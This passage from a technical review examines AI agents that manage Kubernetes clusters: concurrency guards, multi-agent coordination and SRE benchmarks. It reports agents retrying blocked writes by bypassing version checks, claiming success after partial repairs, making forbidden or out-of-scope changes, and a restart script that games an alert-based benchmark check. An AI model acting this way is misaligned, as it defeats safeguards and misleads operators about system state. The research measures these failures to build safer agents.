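- A file gains a new user just before the agent deletes it.
- The approval for a role expires before the agent grants the role.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot of the same data.
- Somebody else is already replacing the same credential.
- The quota for additional workers runs out before the agent scales a job.

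All five changes got past the condition on the facts in every trial. The version check caught three of them, because they altered the record the agent was about to write. It missed the other two, the new file user and the exhausted quota, because the database stored them in other tables.

A version check rejects a change if the object has been modified at all, so it can catch hazards that whoever wrote the condition overlooked. For a change that an agent can easily reverse, such as a new image, checking only the relevant facts avoids needless refusals. Before deleting a disk, it makes sense to require both the right facts and an unchanged version, because the agent can resolve a false alarm with one more read, but missing a hazard means losing the data.

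Adding the missing condition is not always enough. In a further test, Zheng and colleagues made the deletion conditional on finding no users in the other table. This worked if the new user was already on record when the deletion began. If the two operations overlapped, the database checked a version of the table from before the new entry and deleted the file anyway, in all 100 trials. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the same file record first. This added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it works only if every program that can add a user also takes the lock.

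Checking permission in a separate system has a similar weakness. The software first asked a permission service and then wrote to the database. Whenever a test forced the withdrawal of permission between these two steps, the software made an unsafe write. In the timed runs, unsafe writes occurred in at most 0.5% of attempts.

These tests used one database on one machine, and the same team wrote the guards and the program that judged the results. The mechanisms should also work in Kubernetes, where a resourceVersion and a "test" step do the same jobs, but the study did not test them on a cluster.

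### What an agent does after a refusal

When a guard refuses a write, the agent must decide whether to retry. In one experiment, four small models received different messages after 1,839 refusals. A harmful change had taken place in every case, so retrying was wrong.

| Message to the agent | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
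| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and the value found | 1.6% |

A 409 Conflict from Kubernetes that reports a changed version sounds like a technical hitch, and ordinary programs often respond by fetching the new version and resending the request. This is safe for a controller that recalculates its change from the new data, but an agent that updates only the version number bypasses the check's protection. Llama-3.2-3B retried in 87% of cases even when it had the current data, but in only 5% when the message named the failed condition.

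Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and saying that a condition had failed. Naming the failed condition removed another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five-point threshold set in advance for a meaningful difference. The test leaves out harmless changes, after which the agent should try again, so it cannot show whether the clearer messages make agents give up too easily.

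For the nginx upgrade, a tool server could replace the bare conflict error with a message such as "not applied: the image is now nginx:1.17.0, and you expected nginx:1.14.2". The agent can then see that a colleague has already upgraded nginx further.

### When two agents work on the same cluster

A guard on one object cannot protect a decision that depends on another object. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every Deployment with a faulty image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for a service called geo, which is a trial copy that later receives a small share of the service's visitors.

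1. A lists the Deployments and finds three with the faulty image, including geo.
2. B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
3. B creates the canary with that image.
4. A repairs its three Deployments.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image and would have served it to visitors at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the good image. A resourceVersion check would not have helped, because nobody else had changed the three Deployments that A wrote to, and B was creating a new object.

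Databases have two standard methods for handling such conflicts, and Lyu and colleagues tried both on ten workloads in which agents got in each other's way. Under the first, each agent held its locks until its task ended. Agents blocked each other completely 0.81 times per trial on average, each waiting for something the other had locked, and the work went only 4% faster than running the agents one after another. The second method lets agents work freely, checks at the end whether anything they read has changed, and restarts the whole task if so. It was 7% slower than running the agents one after another and used 83% more tokens. Both methods suit database operations that last milliseconds, but an agent may need minutes and often reads far more than it uses.

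Locking only for the length of a single call avoids the waiting but doesn't prevent conflicting changes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents changing the same orders. They produced 4.9 conflicting changes per run, almost the same number as without locks, because each lock had been released by the time the agent had planned its next call.

CoAgent notifies agents of conflicts instead of blocking or restarting them. It sets an order among the agents at the start, say A before B. When A repairs geo, CoAgent notifies B that an image it read has changed. B decides whether this matters and corrects the canary's image with one command, keeping the rest of its work. If a change arrives in the wrong order, CoAgent can undo and reapply it, because each tool records how to reverse a change before making it. Irreversible actions must wait until all agents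 earlier in the order have finished.

The fixed order also prevents agents from correcting each other forever, because CoAgent sends notices about changed readings only to agents later in the order. If every agent received notices of every change, A might adapt to B's change, B to A's adaptation, and so on.

On the ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another and came within 5% of that method's correctness, but used 15% more tokens. Agents without any coordination passed only 13% of the trials. However, CoAgent's guarantee holds only if each agent judges its notifications correctly, and an inexpensive model misjudged their relevance in 5% of trials. The guarantee also requires every change to go through CoAgent's own tools, so agents would not be notified if a colleague ran a kubectl command or a controller adjusted the number of pods.

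*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of explicit controls, argues that such conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. The canary case supports this, since both agents had carried out their tasks correctly on the information they had. Some people expect better models to resolve such conflicts without special software, and a more capable model in A's place might have questioned the new canary, which A saw in its final check but dismissed as outside its task.

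### Changes that span several systems

Many repairs involve more than the cluster. Suppose an agent upgrades a shop's program, changes the shop's record at a payment provider and then emails the customers. Kubernetes can test a condition on the Deployment, but it cannot affect the payment provider or the email.

Atomix, a layer of software between an agent and its tools, treats such a group of actions as one transaction. It notes what the agent reads and changes, and sorts the actions by whether it can hold them back or reverse them:

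- Reversible actions, such as the upgrade, run immediately, and the software keeps a way to undo them.
- Changes that can wait, such as edits to a local file, stay in a buffer.
- Irreversible actions, such as the email, do not run until the whole group is ready.

Once the agent finishes, the software waits for all earlier work on the same resources to end. If an earlier task has meanwhile changed something the agent read, the software cancels the group, undoes the reversible steps and discards the email. Otherwise it sends the email and makes the other changes final.

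Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a step had failed or the agent had relied on stale data. Atomix sent none of them, while a system that acts first and compensates later sent 400. All the systems delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. But the protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out.

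The tool that performs the upgrade also has to wait until the rollout is complete before reporting back. Otherwise Atomix may email the customers while the old version is still running.

No layer above the tools can guarantee that either all of a group's irreversible actions happen or none do. If a group contains an email and a bank transfer, the email may go out before the transfer fails. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only the outside services could prevent this, by reserving an action and then confirming it, and most don't offer that. Atomix can only retry a limited number of times, stop, and report which actions happened and which did not. Reversible changes also become visible before the group is final, so visitors may see an upgrade that Atomix later undoes.

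*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) lists what outside systems would have to provide. These systems would have to accept a shared identifier for everything that belongs to one task, so that the software can reverse it all together. They would also have to treat a write as provisional until the agent confirms it, accept conditions on the data that the agent read, declare which operations are reversible and how, and let an agent try changes on a private copy that takes few resources to create. Kubernetes meets part of this list because it accepts conditions, but only on the object that the request changes.

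Until more services work this way, the order of the steps matters. The agent should make the reversible changes first, each on the condition that the facts it depends on still hold, and confirm that they have taken effect. It should leave the irreversible step until last and, where possible, plan the task so that it has only one such step.

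## Tests of agents on live clusters

Most of the experiments described so far used simulations or a single database. Several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) test agents on Kubernetes incidents, and some run a real cluster. Many have names containing SRE, which stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services working.

### Why a recording cannot test waiting

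Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives the agent a snapshot of a recorded Kubernetes incident in each of its 59 tasks. The snapshot contains alerts, events, logs, metrics, request traces and a map of the application. The agent searches these files with shell commands and submits a list of the objects that caused the incident. It scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed objects that are true causes. For example, if an incident has one true cause and the agent lists it with two other objects, the agent scores one third.

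When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

Snapshots work well for testing diagnosis because every model gets the same evidence. But the files don't change while the agent works, so it can't find out by waiting whether a Pending pod is slow or stuck. The files may show how a count changed before the recording ended, but the agent can't read the next value. It also can't try a repair, because there is no live cluster.

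A long investigation is therefore less useful on a snapshot than on a live system. In the first results, GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that searched for longer tended to list extra objects that had not caused the incident.

### How a live test decides that a service has recovered

A live test usually has five steps:

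1. Software starts a cluster, installs an application and sends it artificial visitors.
2. It injects a fault, for example by changing the port on which one service listens.
3. The agent reads the cluster's state and changes it until it reports that it has finished or runs out of time.
4. A checking program decides whether the service has recovered.
5. The software removes everything, so that the next run starts clean.

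The result depends heavily on the fourth step. Suppose three agents try to repair a service. The first corrects a setting, and the new pods need 55 seconds to start. The second restarts a program that leaks memory and will crash again after two minutes. The third corrects a setting only in the running process, which will lose the correction at the next restart.

| Repair | One look after 10 s | One look after 75 s | 180 s of traffic | 180 s of traffic, then a restart |
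|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct setting, slow start | Fails | Passes | Fails if the first 55 s count | Fails if the first 55 s count |
| Restart of a leaking program | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Correction that a restart removes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Only the first repair is good. A check that runs too early rejects it, and one that ends too soon accepts the other two. Like the agent, the checking program has to choose when to read the status and how long to watch.

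Existing benchmarks differ widely in when they check whether a repair worked. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) replayed recovery plans written by a language model on a live cluster and checked the system's health within 75 seconds. A repair that lasts only two minutes could pass this health check. Of 302 incidents, 48.3% recovered with a plan that also passed the study's offline check.

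ITBench, the live benchmark from which ITBench-AA comes, counts an incident as repaired when its alert clears (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026, *Incident-Arena*). In the original 2025 study, *ITBench*, agents resolved 11.4% of its SRE scenarios. But a script that just restarts pods in a loop passes 8 of the 18 repair problems (44%), because the restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026, *SREGym*). STRATUS, the undo-and-retry system described earlier, passed only one more.

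Testing a benchmark's checks can guard against such shortcuts. Before using a task, Fu and colleagues confirm that its checks pass a scripted correct repair and fail an agent that does nothing. The do-nothing run catches faults that disappear by themselves, which an agent could otherwise get credit for repairing just by waiting.

### One incident at a time

SREGym, first published in May 2026, has 90 problems on live clusters, whose causes include wrong settings, failing disks and overloaded services. The agent first submits a diagnosis in plain language, then makes a repair and reports that it has finished. A language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist of nine questions, and its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of a sample of 100. Ordinary code checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone, whether visitors' requests succeed and whether the system's programs are healthy.

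Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times with each combination of agent and model. They also repeated the whole test with noise, meaning short disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and go away by themselves, such as a crashed pod that restarts. Two disturbances began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

| Agent and model | Noise | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Average time to repair |
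|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 771 s |
| | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% | 885 s |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 1,349 s |
| | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% | 1,283 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 702 s |
| | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% | 737 s |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 376 s |
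| | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% | 398 s |

The times include the investigation, and a run that hits the half-hour limit counts as 1,800 seconds. A run that submits a failed repair after two minutes apparently counts as two minutes. Codex's short times therefore don't prove that it repairs faster, since it also failed more often than Claude Code.

Noise made every pair's diagnoses worse. The agents tended to take the first plausible problem as the cause and stop looking. Checking again three minutes later would have ruled out a two-minute disturbance, but it would not have helped with permanent oddities. In one problem, the fault was a missing setting in the shop's front end, but STRATUS blamed another program's low memory limit, which had been there all along, and never inspected the front end.

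Repair success rates changed by less than two percentage points under noise, except for STRATUS with Sonnet, which dropped 17 points. Clark and colleagues found that this agent often ran out of time. Its undo rule may have contributed, because an unrelated crash just before the second measurement could make a good repair look harmful.

#### Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Agents repaired the service in 22 to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. In runs without noise, these repairs made up 16 to 32% of all successful repairs, depending on the pair of agent and model. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. In other runs, it noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

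Those further attempts depend on checking at the right time. Deliberate pauses made up only about 3 to 6% of the agents' tool calls, but the study does not assess whether the pauses were well timed or long enough.

After a wrong diagnosis, the problem may also come back. SREGym includes metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the trigger has gone. In one, 3,000 requests a second reach a hotel-booking program that gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and tries again up to 30 times. A short burst of load on the processor makes requests time out. If every request used all its retries, the program would have to handle 93,000 attempts a second, so it would remain overloaded after the burst ended. Repairing it requires correcting the settings and the resource limit behind the overload, then restarting the program to clear the retries.

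For these problems, the checking program keeps monitoring the service to distinguish recovery from a relapse. Fu and colleagues found no stated waiting period and no restart test for SREGym's repair checks in general. A repair listed as successful in the table may therefore have lasted, or it may have held only during the check.

The benchmark's 13 problems with new kinds of failure, which include the metastable ones, were much harder than the rest. Without noise, the best pair diagnosed and repaired 28% of them. All these figures come from older models and from demonstration applications with at most about 40 services.

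### Sixty overlapping faults

In SREGym, the agent knows that something is wrong and has one incident to deal with. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a stream of alerts. Its software injects about 60 faults at an increasing rate over a nominal 60 minutes, then adds no new ones for another 30. It withdraws each fault after four to twelve minutes, and on average about six are active at once.

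The software starts the agent every 120 seconds and stops any run that reaches 110 seconds. Each run is a new process, but the agent can keep notes in a folder. The agent has to group the alerts into incidents, name the service and the exact setting or piece of code responsible, and repair the fault before the software removes it.

For each fault, let a, b and c equal 1 if the agent has grouped its alerts correctly, located its cause and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. Let d equal 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action, such as reading a password, at any point in the run. Then

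Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Suppose an agent faces four faults. It completes all three stages for the first, only groups the alerts for the second, and misses the other two. It receives 1, ⅓, 0 and 0 points for the faults, which gives a score of 33.3. One forbidden attempt would halve the score to 16.7.

Because the score uses products, credit for a later stage depends on the earlier ones. An agent that restores a service without naming the cause gets no credit for the repair, but one that names every cause and repairs nothing scores 66.7.

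| Method | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent scores 41.3, the best of the ten methods. It groups alerts with fixed rules and makes one model call per start. Runbook is an ordinary program that applies a fixed remedy to each type of alert, such as a rollback when many requests fail. It has the highest repair rate in the main comparison, 2.4%, or about four of the roughly 180 faults in its three runs.

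#### A rollback two minutes before the deadline

Tian and colleagues describe two runs in which a Deployment had the wrong image version, the same kind of fault as nginx:1.161. In both, the right fix was a rollback.

In the first run, the fault began at minute 62 and Keep-agent rolled the service back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, before the software removed the fault at minute 72, so the repair counted.

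In the second run, Claude Code also found the right service. It made two changes to the settings, which had no effect, and then tried a change that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It started the rollback at minute 52. The software withdrew the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so the repair did not count.

If that rollback had taken as long as Keep-agent's, the service would have recovered at about minute 57. On a real cluster, nobody withdraws a fault after a few minutes, so the same rollback would probably have ended the outage. Claude Code lost time on wrong attempts, which would have prolonged a real outage too, but the benchmark scores a late repair the same as no repair.

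Withdrawing a fault may also create a hazard for slow agents. The rollback tool returns a Deployment to its previous version. If Claude Code had used it at minute 55, just after the software restored the good image, the previous version might have been the one with the bad image.

### How much the schedule explains

The agent starts two to six times during a fault that lasts four to twelve minutes. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that grouped many faults typically detected a fault after 146 to 189 seconds, which leaves at most about a minute and a half of a four-minute fault. If a rollback takes five minutes to show its effect, as Keep-agent's did, the agent needs about eight minutes to detect the fault and see the effect. If fault lifetimes are spread evenly between four and twelve minutes, half of the faults end before then.

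Some alerts fire too late to catch short faults. On one of the three applications, the alert for a Deployment with too few available pods fires only after the shortage has lasted five minutes, so a four-minute fault would not trigger it.

The 110-second limit also keeps the agent from following its own repair. If a rollout takes three minutes, the process that started it ends first, and the next process has to continue from notes. None of the 19 tools pauses or waits for a condition, so the agent can wait only by ending its turn. The test therefore determines when the agent checks again and can't measure whether the agent would have chosen a good time.

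Tian and colleagues also ran the ReAct agent, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, on short schedules with five or ten faults that stayed until the end of the run.

| Schedule | Alerts grouped | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults, no withdrawal | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults, no withdrawal | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults, withdrawn after 4 to 12 min | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

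In the short runs, the repair rate falls from half to almost zero, while the agent groups alerts about as well as before. Time pressure probably explains much of the drop. But the short runs also used different machines, faults, starting intervals and benchmark versions, and the researchers treat them only as a qualitative contrast. A fairer comparison would keep the same 60 faults and change only their lifetimes.

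The agent also failed for reasons other than time. With five faults and no withdrawal, it still failed to repair half of them. With ten, it most often acted on the right service but did not fix the fault. In the long runs, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions were on faulty services that it never repaired. Some of those actions may have been right but late, like Claude Code's rollback, while others were the wrong remedy.

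Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were not the strongest models available, to keep each run under $8, because an operations team would have to process many alerts a day. Results also vary between runs, so small differences in the main comparison mean little. On one application, the same agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 with three different fault sequences.

The benchmark also measures side effects by comparing each agent with a run on the same schedule in which nobody acted. Tian and colleagues recorded that run only once per release of the benchmark, so chance affects these figures too. Visitors experienced 50% more failed or slow requests with one method than with no agent, and 23% fewer with the best method. Nearly half of Keep-agent's actions with Kimi K2.5 hit services that had no active fault. Some were probably repairs for faults that had already gone, but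 the figures don't separate these from plain mistakes.

### Recovery under sustained load

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, has 20 tasks and gives an agent an hour for each incident. The tasks run on three applications: the business program ERPNext, the online shop Saleor and a chat service modelled on Slack. It also has the most careful final check. After the agent has finished, new visitors use the service for 180 seconds, and the share of successful requests, the error rate and the response times must stay within limits measured on a healthy system.

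A second set of checks determines whether the repair was safe. The software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and the repair must still work. The agent must not have changed anything outside a permitted list or damaged protected data. A run passes only if it meets both sets of checks.

Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 runs. The best pass rate is 64.3% according to the abstract. For GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, the pass rate is 65% in the conclusion but 60% in the detailed results. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 44%. With only 20 tasks, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

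More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost per run more than doubled.

#### When agents stop

The researchers compared each agent's actions with a reference repair. The agent carried out every step of that repair in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of these runs passed. Most of the runs that did not pass fall into two groups of nearly equal size.

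In 340 runs, the repair was safe but the service did not perform well enough during the final check. Sometimes the agent had stopped too early, while a queue was still emptying or a restart was under way. More often, the fault had left damage that waiting would not have removed, such as duplicate records. In another 329 runs, the agent failed a safety check, often because it changed something again after repairing it. For example, agents moved a maintenance job from one harmful time to another, or raised a limit on database connections beyond what the task allowed.

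Agents that had made the full repair also differed in how they behaved before reporting success:

| Behaviour after the full repair | Runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further changes | 638 | 70% |
| Further changes | 931 | 53% |
| Reported success within 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| Reported after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| Reported after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |
| Fewer than 5 status reads | 518 | 63% |
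| 5 to 8 status reads | 444 | 66% |
| 9 or more status reads | 607 | 52% |

Runs in which the agent reported quickly did better even within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough runs to compare, so task difficulty explains only part of the pattern. The slow runs probably did worse because the agent could see that something was still wrong, or because it used the time to make harmful changes. These results don't mean that agents should report sooner and check less, since a longer wait gives the service more time to recover before the final check begins, provided the agent changes nothing more. Fu and colleagues advise verifying the repair under load and then leaving it alone, which is consistent with these results.

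False reports were more common after partial repairs. On the tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 runs. They reported success in 549 of these runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Across all runs, 325 ended without a report because the agent reached a time or step limit. This was a common failure for the two GPT-6 models. The agents had no clock to consult, only occasional time signals from their environment.

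#### A check that came one second after the repair

One small experiment isolates the effect of a check's timing. Fu and colleagues changed a task so that a hidden program restored the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 17 runs, one agent reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved six times. In all 17 runs of the normal task, the agent repaired the fault and reported this correctly.

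All 11 false reports followed a test write that succeeded just before the fault returned. The agents had checked the actual effect of their repair, as earlier sections recommend, but only once and too soon. A few more test writes over the next ten seconds would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The benchmark's check, which lasts 180 seconds, rejected every false report.

### The newest results

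Incident-Arena provides the best available evidence on strong recent models because it includes GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A higher figure comes from SREGym-Lite, a selection of 21 faults from SREGym. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's new operations agent diagnosed and repaired all 21 and was faster than its competitors.

That result shows rapid progress on the easier problems, since the best pair in the main SREGym study scored 61% on the full set. But the two sets differ, and 21 faults is a small sample. If each fault ran once, an agent with a true success rate of 87% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect result.

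The faults in the small set may also need little investigation. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with no language-model agent. Ordinary code gathers evidence from the cluster once, and a tool named Jev picks the most likely cause from a list. The program passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76%) on the same 21 faults without waiting to check the cluster again, typically in under 15 seconds. It does not attempt repairs, where the timing problems arise.

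### What each test measures

None of the live benchmarks scores premature action or the use of stale state. Incident-Arena detects agents that report success too early, but not agents that take a dependent step too early. In SRE-Marathon, some of the agents' actions on services with no active fault were probably based on old information, but the score doesn't separate these from the rest. The best measurements of what the live benchmarks miss come from other tests. The regret score combines the number of checks with delay in a simulation, and ShiftGuard measures writes based on stale state in a database.

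A live test could fill both gaps. To test for premature action, researchers could ask an agent to upgrade nginx and then delete a configuration file that only the old version reads. The cluster's records would show whether any old pods were still running when the agent deleted the file. To test for action on stale state, researchers could have a second program update nginx to 1.17.0 between the agent's read and its write, and count how often the agent reverts nginx to 1.16.1.

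In the table, "counted" means the researchers report a figure that does not affect the score, and a dash means the test does not measure the item.

| Test | Premature action | Stale state | Number of checks | Delay | Lasting recovery | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Wait (simulation) | – | – | Scored | Scored | – | – |
| ShiftGuard (database) | – | Scored | – | – | – | – |
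| ITBench-AA (snapshots) | – | – | Turns counted | – | – | – |
| SREGym (live) | – | – | Tool calls counted | Time to diagnosis and repair counted | Only for some problems | – |
| SRE-Marathon (live) | – | – | Tool calls counted | Time to detection, location and repair counted | Scored until the fault's withdrawal | Actions outside the incident and harm to visitors counted, forbidden actions scored |
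| Incident-Arena (live) | – | – | Status reads counted | Time from repair to report counted | Scored over 180 s of traffic or after a restart | Scored |
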